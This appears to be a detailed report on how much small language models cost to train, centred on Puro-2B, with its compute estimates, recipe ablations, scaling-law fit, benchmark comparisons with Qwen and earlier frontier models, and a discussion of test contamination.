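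NanoColibri cost more than the January nanochat run but used much less training compute. The 6ND formula, counting only the parameters active for each token, gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, about a quarter of the nanochat figure, although the GPUs ran for nearly four times as many hours. This implies a utilisation of just over 3%. Some of the 90 hours may have gone on work other than training, but the chips evidently did little arithmetic for most of the time paid for.

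### From $800 to $4,000

The largest nanochat model with a published cost has 32 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. According to an earlier edition of *nanochat*, training covered 38 billion tokens and took 33 hours on eight H100s, at a cost of about $800. The run used 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND formula, ten times as much as the January run, and GPU utilisation was 46%. The previous section's estimate that $1,000 buys 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP at rental prices is therefore realistic for a well-tuned program on a single machine.

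Pricing an older recipe on newer chips also shows what a few thousand dollars buys. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long H100s and older cards would take to train the Pythia models, each on about 300 billion tokens. They extrapolated from a few training steps on random data, so their figures assume that nothing goes wrong.

| Model | Days on eight H100s | Cost at $3.25 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
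| Pythia-160M | 1 | $600 |
| Pythia-410M | 3 | $1,900 |
| Pythia-1B | 4 | $2,500 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 15 | $9,400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | $20,000 |

The original Pythia-1B run used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could repeat it with the same settings in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

Many researchers could not afford even these sums. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their institution's machines, where a typical researcher could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Only 17% reported pretraining models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. With that access, a researcher could repeat a nanochat run but would struggle to repeat Pythia-1B, which needs weeks on four A100s.

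The most expensive run in this range is 1.5-Pints, a 2024 model with 1.56 billion parameters. According to *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), training took nine days on eight A100s, or 1,728 GPU-hours. That would cost about $2,900 at $1.67 per A100-hour, the price implied by the $20 llm.c run of the same year. The commonly cited figure of about $4,000 implies a price of $2.31 per A100-hour.

1.5-Pints tried to save compute by using better text. Its collection of 57 billion tokens was mostly explanatory writing, such as research papers, books and parliamentary debates, with some text generated by other models. Training used 115 billion tokens, including fine-tuning and a final stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The model must therefore have gone through most of the collection about twice.

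The 1.5-Pints paper reports that its model did better than comparable models on MT-Bench while using 15 to 25 times less training data. GPT-4 grades the answers in MT-Bench's conversations, and clear replies that follow instructions score well. Such replies depend heavily on the later training stages, so the result is good evidence that a small team could build a useful chatbot for this price, but it doesn't show how much the choice of pretraining text helped.

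### What the extra money bought

Projects use different software and training text, which makes their results hard to compare. The nanochat models are easier to compare with each other because they share one codebase and differ mainly in size. *nanochat-d24* lists official scores for the 20-layer, $100 chatbot and approximate scores for a 30-layer version that would cost somewhat less than the $800 model.

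| Test | Guessing level | 20 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 38.8% | about 70% |
| MMLU | 25% | 31.5% | about 40% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 4.6% | about 20% |

Spending a few hundred dollars more greatly improved scores on easy science questions, where the $100 model did not do much better than guessing. The gain on MMLU, which tests a much wider range of knowledge, was far smaller. The MMLU and GSM8K scores are also partly due to training on similar questions. According to Willison, the original model's fine-tuning data included 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training material and 8,000 GSM8K problems.

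Across projects, cost is a poor guide even to the amount of compute.

| Run | Cost | Training tokens | Training compute, in FLOP | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c, smallest GPT-2 | $20 | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^17 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | $73 | 8.8 billion | 4.3 × 10^19 | 5.9 × 10^17 |
| NanoColibri | $180 to $260 | 5.4 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 | about 5 × 10^16 |
| nanochat, 32 layers | $800 | 38 billion | 4.3 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^17 |
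| 1.5-Pints | $2,900 to $4,000 | 115 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | about 3 × 10^17 |

At the price per unit of compute of the two nanochat runs, $4,000 would buy 50 to 55 times the compute of the $73 run, enough to train a model of the same size on about 50 times as much text. Owning cheap hardware can provide much more compute for the same money. Luo and colleagues priced the smaller of their two main runs at $4,400 on their own consumer cards, and it used ten times as much compute as 1.5-Pints.

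## Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for $4,400 to $6,900

Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory in China published Puro-2B in August 2026. Its training run is the best documented in this price range. They released the weights, the training and data-processing code, the list of text sources, and ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from different recipes and budgets. Readers can compare the checkpoints to see how the score changes with spending and what some parts of the recipe contributed.

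Puro-2B copies the design of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its training started from random weights. Luo and colleagues made one change, giving Puro-2B separate tables of numbers for reading tokens in and for scoring possible next tokens, where Qwen3-1.7B uses one table for both. With 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary and 2,048 numbers per token, the extra table adds about 0.3 billion parameters and brings the total to two billion.

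### Two phases of training

The team moved from 24 RTX 5090s in the first phase to 96 in the second after Yanfu Investments provided more compute. They ran several versions of the second phase, varying its length and the order of the text, and two of these are the main runs.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, shared | 439 billion tokens, 10.4 days, $1,840 | 439 billion tokens, 10.4 days, $1,840 |
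| Phase 2 | 480 billion tokens, 3.6 days, $2,530 | 960 billion tokens, 7.2 days, $5,050 |
| Order of the text in phase 2 | Random | From lower to higher quality |
| Total GPU-hours | 14,262 | 22,514 |
| Total days | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| Total cost at $0.31 per GPU-hour | $4,370 | $6,890 |

The first phase used mostly general English text, and the second shifted towards mathematics and code. Mathematics rose from 7% of the tokens to 18% and code from 8% to 12%, while English fell from 73% to 59%. Most of the rest was Chinese. The full second phase was also longer, so the model trained on 171 billion tokens of mathematics in it, compared with 32 billion in the first.

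Luo and colleagues chose the training text by testing 39 samples on a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had already been trained on 86 billion tokens. They trained a separate copy of the model on each sample, for about 8.4 billion tokens, and compared the copies on 15 tests. The samples came from different sources and, for large sources with quality scores, from different quality levels. The sample of DCLM's web text with the highest quality scores ranked third, and one from a quarter of the way down by quality score ranked eleventh, so the team kept only about the top 5% of that source.

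These rankings are weak evidence. The copies solved 3% or less of the GSM8K problems and scored 30% to 32% on MMLU, little better than guessing. Averaged over the 15 tests, the best sample scored less than one point higher than the fourteenth-best. The team used the results as a guide and set the final proportions by hand. It did not measure how much training the selection saved.

### Scores beside three Qwen models

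Alibaba has released a series of models of about this size, which makes them a natural comparison. Luo and colleagues tested the base version of each model themselves, using the same program and prompts. On six tests, the models wrote out their answers. On the other nine, the program checked which of the supplied answers each model assigned the highest probability. Some multiple-choice tests can be presented in two formats, and for those they counted each model's higher score.

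| Test | Qwen2-1.5B | Puro-2B, $4,400 | Puro-2B, $6,900 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval | 27.4 | 20.7 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 51.2 |
| MMLU | 56.4 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 30.4 | 37.6 |
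| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 69.8 | 66.8 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 83.8 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 71.9 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 70.5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
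| SocialIQA (social situations) | 63.4 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 59.7 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| BBH (varied multi-step reasoning) | 31.7 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 42.6 | 51.2 |
| Average, mathematics and code | 40.3 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| Average, other 11 tests | 60.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Average, all 15 tests | 55.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 60.7 | 65.3 |

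The $4,400 model performs about as well as Qwen2-1.5B. Its average score is 0.4 points higher, but that lead depends on BBH, where it is 9.4 points ahead. On the other 14 tests, it is 0.2 points behind on average. It trails by 1.7 points on the four mathematics and code tests, although it does better on MATH, the harder of the two mathematics tests.

The $6,900 model has a more secure lead over Qwen2-1.5B, beating it on 13 of the 15 tests, and would still be about two points ahead without BBH. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, it wins only on BoolQ and WinoGrande, both by less than a point. Qwen3-1.7B is far ahead of it, especially in writing programs. Puro-2B has about 30% more parameters than the two older Qwen models, so it costs more to run.

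### A 19-fold gap in cost

Luo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2-1.5B cost $84,300 to train, about 19 times as much as the $4,400 Puro-2B run. They worked this out from the model's size and the amount of text Alibaba disclosed, assuming rented H100s at 70% utilisation. Their figures imply that the gap has two parts:

19.3 ≈ 5.9 (less compute) × 3.3 (cheaper compute)

The factor of 5.9 is the ratio of the compute used to train Qwen2-1.5B, about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, to the compute used in the smaller Puro-2B run, 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The factor of 3.3 comes from comparing the team's own consumer cards with rented H100s, and would disappear if both runs had used rented H100s at 70% utilisation.

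Better methods explain only part of the factor of 5.9. Alibaba trained Qwen2-1.5B on about 7 trillion tokens, roughly 4,500 per parameter, while the smaller Puro-2B run used about 460 per parameter. A small model improves less and less with extra text, so stopping earlier saves a lot of compute and lowers the score only a little. Alibaba could have made the same choice in 2024, but its model would have been somewhat weaker for its size. Newer text also helped Puro-2B, whose largest source of mathematics, UltraData-Math, dates from 2026.

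When more models are compared, their ranking by dollars differs from their ranking by FLOP. The compute figures below follow from the GPU-hours or token counts that Luo and colleagues used to estimate costs.

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Estimated cost | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, smaller run | 1.1 × 10^22 | $4,400 | 55.5 |
| YuLan-Mini, 2.4 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^22 | $48,500 | 58.8 |
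| Puro-2B, larger run | 1.7 × 10^22 | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B | 2.8 × 10^22 | $36,400 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 6.5 × 10^22 | $84,300 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | $216,800 | 60.7 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10^23 | $718,800 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | $478,600 | 65.3 |

YuLan-Mini scored a point higher than the larger Puro-2B run with slightly less compute. It appears seven times as expensive because Luo and colleagues priced its data-centre chips at $1.79 an hour. Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B scored almost six points higher with about 1.7 times the compute, although that compute figure relies on a token count for the whole Falcon-H1 family, which may not be exact for this model. Puro-2B is the cheapest model for its score at the prices Luo and colleagues assume, but its recipe is not the most compute-efficient.

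On these estimates, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B also used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose AI. Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B scored between those two models with less than a third of that amount.

### How the score rises with spending

Luo and colleagues trained five random-order versions of phase 2, which show what a smaller budget would buy. The learning rate fell to the same final value in each.

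| Phase 2 tokens | Total cost | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | Average of 15 tests | Fitted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 billion | $2,160 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| 120 billion | $2,470 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| 240 billion | $3,100 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| 480 billion | $4,370 | 56.0 | 20.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| 960 billion | $6,890 | 55.7 | 20.7 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

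The average rises steadily, but some individual scores fluctuate. GSM8K falls by six points between the second and third budgets and then rises by almost 14. HumanEval is no higher at $6,890 than at $4,370, and both scores are lower than at $2,470.

The fitted averages come from a formula that Luo and colleagues call the Puro Cost Scaling Law:

P = a + b log2(C − C_P1)

P is the average score, C is the total cost in dollars, and C_P1 is the $1,840 cost of phase 1, so C − C_P1 is the amount spent on phase 2. Each time that amount doubles, the predicted score rises by b points. Fitting the formula to the five averages gives a ≈ 43.5 and b ≈ 1.034. For the $4,370 run, phase 2 cost $2,530, whose base-2 logarithm is about 11.3, so the predicted score is 43.5 + 1.034 × 11.3 ≈ 55.2.

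At $4,370, the fitted score is only about 0.05 points above Qwen2-1.5B's, while the fit's typical error is 0.21 points. Because the curve is so flat, an error of that size in either direction could put the cost of matching Qwen2-1.5B anywhere between $4,000 and $4,700. The real uncertainty is probably greater. According to *Puro 2B Base*, the thu-pacman team's page for the model, each of the five data points comes from a single run and the fit has no uncertainty interval.

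The formula does not apply to budgets of $1,840 or less, because the logarithm of C − C_P1 is undefined there. As the budget falls toward $1,840, the predicted score drops without limit. A real model at the end of phase 1 would have an ordinary score, though probably a poor one for the compute spent, because the learning rate was still about 100 times its final value. A team with $1,000 would plan a shorter first phase instead of stopping partway through this one. None of the five runs tested a shorter first phase, and the cheapest run cost $2,160.

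The formula also can't predict what a larger model would achieve, because all five runs trained models with two billion parameters and it has no term for model size. If the trend continued far beyond the data, reaching Qwen2.5-1.5B's score with randomly ordered text would cost more than $100,000. A team with that much money would do better to change the recipe or train a larger model.

### Cheaper chips and less exact arithmetic

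Luo and colleagues estimate separate savings for four parts of their recipe. The largest comes from the choice of chip. At their prices of $0.31 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $4.00 for a rented H200, the RTX 5090 provides 2.77 times as much peak 16-bit computing per dollar. They calculated this ratio from specifications and prices, not from a training comparison. If the RTX 5090 were rented at $0.69 an hour, its advantage would shrink to about 1.2 times, and at $1.39 the H200 would provide more computing per dollar.

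The team used FP8 arithmetic from the first training step. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software has to rescale the model's numbers to use those values well. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a few unusually large entries stretch the range and leave only coarse steps for the rest. The team therefore used a separate scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights and each group of 128 intermediate values. They kept more precise formats for attention, the optimiser's records and the master copy of the weights.

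To measure how much FP8 reduces quality, Puro-2B's developers trained pairs of models, one in FP8 and one in BF16, at five sizes from 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. FP8 raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.004 in every pair. After accounting for the extra compute needed to offset this, they estimated that training in FP8 was 1.34 times as fast. Matching the quality of the larger Puro-2B run in BF16 would have taken about 30,300 GPU-hours instead of 22,700.

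### An optimiser with controlled steps

The optimiser is the rule that turns the calculated adjustments into changes to the parameters. For most of its large matrices, Puro-2B uses MuonH, a variant of the Muon optimiser. Muon treats each matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate it.

MuonH also fixes the size of each matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If W is the matrix, R its size at the start of training, u the update from Muon and η the learning rate, one training step has two parts:

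W′ = W − η R u / ‖u‖

W_new = R W′ / ‖W′‖

The optimiser first moves the matrix by a distance equal to a fraction η of the matrix's size, then scales the result back to the original size.

This works because modern language models rescale the numbers passing between their layers. Doubling every entry in one of these matrices has little effect on the output, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the matrix. With ordinary Muon, matrices grow or shrink during training, so the relative size of the updates drifts even if the programmer has chosen the learning rate carefully. MuonH keeps the relative size exactly on the planned schedule.

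Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a model with 170 million parameters. Ordinary Muon reached a loss of 3.073 and MuonH reached 3.029. They then ran ordinary Muon again, adjusting its learning rate throughout so that its relative updates matched MuonH's, and it reached 3.030. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from controlling the relative size of the updates rather than from holding the matrices at a fixed size. In the uncorrected run, the relative updates shrank quickly early in training. That run had the lower loss at first but fell behind near the end.

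The team also used this control to plan the learning-rate schedule. In trials with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, higher peak rates worked best when the rate declined over most of the run. The team therefore lowered the rate over nearly all of phase 2 rather than only briefly at the end.

The estimate that Muon needs 1.19 times as much compute as MuonH comes from training models of five sizes with each optimiser. The team fitted loss curves of the same shape to both sets of results and calculated how much more compute Muon needed to reach the same loss. Leaving out one size at a time gave estimates between 1.17 and 1.28. The estimate may somewhat overstate MuonH's advantage, because the team searched for Muon's best settings only at the two smallest sizes and extrapolated them to the other three. The team also trained these models on 20 tokens per parameter, while the full run used 700.

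### Saving the best text for last

Many sources came with quality scores, but the scores weren't comparable across sources, so Luo and colleagues sorted documents only within each source, from lower to higher quality. They put sources without scores in random order. They then cut every source into 376 slices and trained on the first slice of every source, then the second, and so on. This kept the mixture of subjects nearly the same throughout training while the quality of the scored text rose.

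Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training to let the parameters settle, which means the text that comes last changes the model least. Because Puro-2B's best text came last, the team stopped lowering the rate at step 218,000 and held it constant for about the last 29 billion tokens. The parameters then kept fluctuating, so the team averaged six checkpoints from the last 3 billion tokens to smooth out the fluctuations.

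| Version of the full phase 2 | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|
| Random order, falling learning rate | 56.0 |
| Ordered text, falling learning rate | 57.2 |
| Ordered text, constant rate from step 218,000, last checkpoint | 57.1 |
| Ordered text, constant rate from step 218,000, six checkpoints averaged | 57.8 |
| Ordered text, constant rate from step 215,000, six checkpoints averaged | 56.8 |

Ordering the text accounts for 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained over random order. Averaging helped only after a period at a constant learning rate. With a falling rate, it made no difference to the ordered version and lowered the random-order version's score by 0.4 points. Starting the constant rate 3,000 steps earlier gave a worse result than the ordinary falling rate. Luo and colleagues picked the best of these variants by its score, so some of the remaining 0.6 points may be luck.

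The team used the cost formula to estimate how much the random-order recipe would have to cost to reach the same scores. It would cost $11,360 to match ordering alone and $16,550 to match the full method, or 1.65 and 2.40 times the actual cost. Both estimates are well beyond the largest budget the team measured. At $16,550, the random-order run would need about 2.8 trillion tokens in phase 2, roughly three times what the team had collected for that phase. The team would have had to find more text of similar quality or repeat what it had, and either could change the trend.

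The factor of 2.40 also depends heavily on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The final model solved 51 of them, and the random-order version solved 34. Those 17 extra problems account for almost 40% of the gain in the average. Refitting the formula to the other 14 tests lowers the factor to about 1.7. A saving of this kind is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to state to two decimal places.

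Fine-tuning is a better test of whether the improvement is real. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the random-order model and the final model three times on each of the same three sets of examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Measured on | Random order | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grade-school mathematics | GSM8K | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Larger set of mathematics and code | GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.1 |
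| Mixed subjects | Average of 15 tests | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The final model stayed ahead on average in all three cases, and in every repetition of the two mathematical ones. This suggests that the gain was more than a temporary effect of the last text the model had read. After fine-tuning on mixed subjects, however, the final model did better on 10 of the 15 tests but slightly worse on HumanEval, where its lead before fine-tuning had been largest. The repetitions varied only the order of the fine-tuning examples, so they don't measure how much two pretraining runs with the same recipe would differ by chance.

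### Why the savings do not multiply

Multiplying the four factors (2.77 × 1.34 × 1.19 × 2.40) gives an implied total saving of 10.6 times, but Luo and colleagues warn against treating such a product as a measured result, because each factor has a different baseline. The chip factor is based on list prices and peak speeds. The FP8 and MuonH factors come from comparisons of small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The factor for ordering and averaging comes from test scores of full-sized models and relies on an extrapolated curve.

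The savings may also overlap. For example, a training method that makes better use of each token could leave less for the ordering of the text to improve. To measure the combined effect, the team would have had to train the full model with different combinations of the changes, and they did not have enough compute. Nobody has trained the baseline that a tenfold saving implies, which is a model using BF16, ordinary Muon and randomly ordered text on rented H200s.

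The breakdown of the cost gap with Qwen2-1.5B avoids this problem because it splits a single ratio into compute and price, but it cannot show which methods saved the compute.

### Limitations and outside checks

Luo and colleagues did not search all of their training text for copies of the test questions. They acknowledge that copies could explain part of the advantage of ordering the text if they were more common in the text used last. Given the results after fine-tuning, they doubt that copies explain all of it. They also left Chinese tests out of the comparison because Chinese ability was not a main goal, although about a tenth of the training text was Chinese.

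A limited search found no independent replication of the run and no detailed published criticism of it. Others have begun to reuse the model. One example is liodon-ai's *Puro 2B Base FP8*, which compresses the finished weights from 4.1 GB to 2.7 GB. Compressing the weights does not test the training recipe or its cost.

A full replication would need Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-v2 collection, which supplies about half of the training text, as well as a set of RTX 5090s. The collection's licence allows people to train models on the text but not to share the raw data, so another team would have to get access from Nvidia and rebuild that part of the dataset with the published processing code. Repeating only the smaller run's second phase from the released phase 1 checkpoint would take about 8,250 GPU-hours, or $2,530 at the original rate. That would be the cheapest direct check of the claim that $4,400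 is enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, but it would not test the first phase.

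## How cheap models score against earlier frontier models

Puro-2B solves school-level arithmetic problems about as well as the best models of 2022. On a broad test of knowledge, it scores slightly below the best model of 2021. GPT-4 scores far higher than Puro-2B on every test. The table compares Puro-2B with five models that were at or near the frontier when they were released.

| Model | Date | Training compute, in FLOP | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
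|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9 | 33 (fine-tuned) | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 8.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | undisclosed | 70.0 | 57.1 | 34.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25, estimated | 86.4 | 92.0 | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Puro-2B | August 2026 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 30.3 | 31.1 |

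The GPT-3 scores come from the papers that introduced the four tests, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2020 and 2021), Cobbe and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2021). The PaLM scores come from Google's *PaLM* paper (2022), except on MATH, where they come from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* by Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but has no MATH scores, so the table uses scores that Google obtained from newer versions of both models for its *Gemini* report later in 2023. The compute figure for GPT-4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

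The prompts also differed, except on MMLU, where every model's prompt included five example questions with answers. On GSM8K, Luo and colleagues gave Puro-2B four worked examples and Google gave PaLM eight, while Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of similar problems. On HumanEval, Puro-2B's prompt included three examples and the prompts for PaLM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included none, which probably favours Puro-2B.

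*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that exact scores are very sensitive to settings like these. A widely used testing program also marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as incorrect until Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues helped its developers fix it, as they describe in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). Luo and colleagues used a different program, but a gap of a few points between two rows of the table still means little.

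### Which year each test points to

Puro-2B's MMLU score is between GPT-3's and Gopher's, and closer to Gopher's. That is just short of the frontier at the end of 2021. Puro-2B used about 1/34 of Gopher's training compute.

On GSM8K, Puro-2B scores slightly higher than PaLM and GPT-3.5, so on this benchmark it matches a later frontier, that of 2022. It used about 1/150 of PaLM's compute.

Puro-2B's score of 30.3% on MATH is also close to a 2022 result, but only to that of a specialised model. PaLM itself solved 8.8% of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, and the resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6% in June 2022.

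On HumanEval, Puro-2B scores about as well as frontier models from 2021 or early 2022. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that Codex, a GPT model trained on public code, scored 28.8%. Puro-2B solved eight more of the 164 problems than PaLM did, too small a difference to say with confidence which model is better.

The cheaper runs scored lower. The $2,160 version of Puro-2B scored 49.7% on MMLU, above GPT-3, but the nanochat models, which cost $100 to $800, did not reach that level. A team with a few thousand dollars and access to cheap consumer cards can beat the 2020 frontier on all four tests and match the 2022 frontier on some of them. No result in this price range comes close to GPT-4.

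### Test questions in the training text

A model can score well on a test because its training text contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. Luo and colleagues did not search all of Puro-2B's training text for test questions. They relied mostly on cleaning by the datasets' publishers, many of whom report removing some test material.

The older scores aren't entirely free of contamination either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a check after training found 132 problems from the Winograd test of pronoun understanding in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. The training text also contained the source passages for several reading tests, but not the questions and answers.

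*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) asks whether a single verbatim copy of a test in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the same size as Puro-2B's, gives a model an unfair advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a version of this question by pretraining models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test.

Models trained on text with ten or fewer copies of the problems solved hardly more of them than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, however many copies the training text had contained.

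For the largest of these models, 100 copies of the MATH test made up about 2% of the training text, while one copy would be about a millionth of Puro-2B's corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, and Puro-2B had a very long training run for its size. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and Puro-2B is almost six times the size of the largest model they trained. A few accidental copies are still unlikely to explain a MATH score of 30%.

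Reworded questions are harder to rule out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from another developer. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, the test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces.

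Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a test, then scored it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the one the model had never seen in any form. When reworded items made up a more realistic four in every 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not change, so the models had improved at MuSR without noticeably improving at reasoning in general.

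The size of the effect varies a lot by test. On MBPP, training on reworded problems added 7 points on the unseen half. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no natural equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so the MuSR result shows what contamination at that rate could do but doesn't imply that it inflated Olmo 3's own score. MBPP asks for routine functions such as flattening a nested list, so any large collection of code almost certainly contains equivalents, and a model that learns from them has learned some ordinary programming.

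Standard filters remove few reworded questions. None that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had found. Their method is much more thorough, but just converting 260 GB of text into a searchable form took two days on eight H100s. At about four bytes per token, doing the same for all of Puro-2B's training text would take roughly 8,300 H100-hours, or $27,000 at $3.25 an hour. For a team with a budget of a few thousand dollars, a full audit could cost several times as much as the training run.

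Smaller collections are much easier to check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit that searched 1,535 training tasks for copies, near-copies and semantic equivalents of 3,251 test items, including those of GSM8K and a subset of MATH. A team like Puro-2B's could do this for its instruction data and its mathematics text, where the risk is greatest. It could also follow Schaeffer and colleagues and, at very little cost, retest the model on problems with changed numbers.

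Contamination also affects the comparison with the Qwen models. According to earlier work cited in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the pretraining text of early Qwen versions may have included parts of some widely used tests. If so, the Qwen scores used as targets for Puro-2B were somewhat too high.

### Training aimed at the tests

A developer can raise scores without using any test questions by training on text that resembles the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much of the apparent progress in language models comes from this practice. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

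They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and no significant difference remained between the two groups. When they fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models outscored the rest by about as much as the newer models had. With all models fine-tuned, the improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large as it had first appeared.

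Puro-2B's recipe includes several of the practices that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have in mind. Its second phase contained 12.7 billion tokens of instruction data, and much of the rest was mathematics and code. The team chose its data sources partly by how well small trial models scored on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. One large source, the web text from DCLM, had already been filtered to favour pages resembling instruction data.

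Comparing models of similar size shows the effect of such choices. Luo and colleagues measured all the scores below themselves.

| Model | Estimated training cost | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | $1.5 million | 57.6 | 28.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | $41,000 | 55.2 | 33.8 | 14.8 |
| Puro-2B | $6,900 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | $66,000 | 48.2 | 68.3 | 27.2 |

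Llama-3.2-3B and Puro-2B have nearly the same MMLU score, but Puro-2B solves twice as many GSM8K problems. MobileLLM-R1-950M, which Meta designed for mathematics and code, has half as many parameters as Puro-2B and scores higher on GSM8K but much lower on MMLU. These differences reflect what each developer wanted the model to do at least as much as how efficiently they trained it.

A rough correction shows how much this could change the dates. Subtracting the average advantages that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found would leave Puro-2B with about 50 on MMLU and 41 on GSM8K. The MMLU score would still lie between GPT-3's and Gopher's, but the GSM8K score would be well below PaLM's. The true correction for Puro-2B could be larger or smaller, since the averages come from models released by 2024. Some of the models it is compared with also had a similar advantage. OpenAI, for example, included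 part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data.

The GSM8K score still reflects real skill, because a model that solves 60% of unseen arithmetic problems can do arithmetic, whatever it was trained on. But the older models could have gained much of the same skill from a short, cheap round of fine-tuning, so the comparison exaggerates how much more capability a unit of compute now produces. The skill may also be narrow. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on nine of the ten tests in a standard collection did clearly worse on the one left out.

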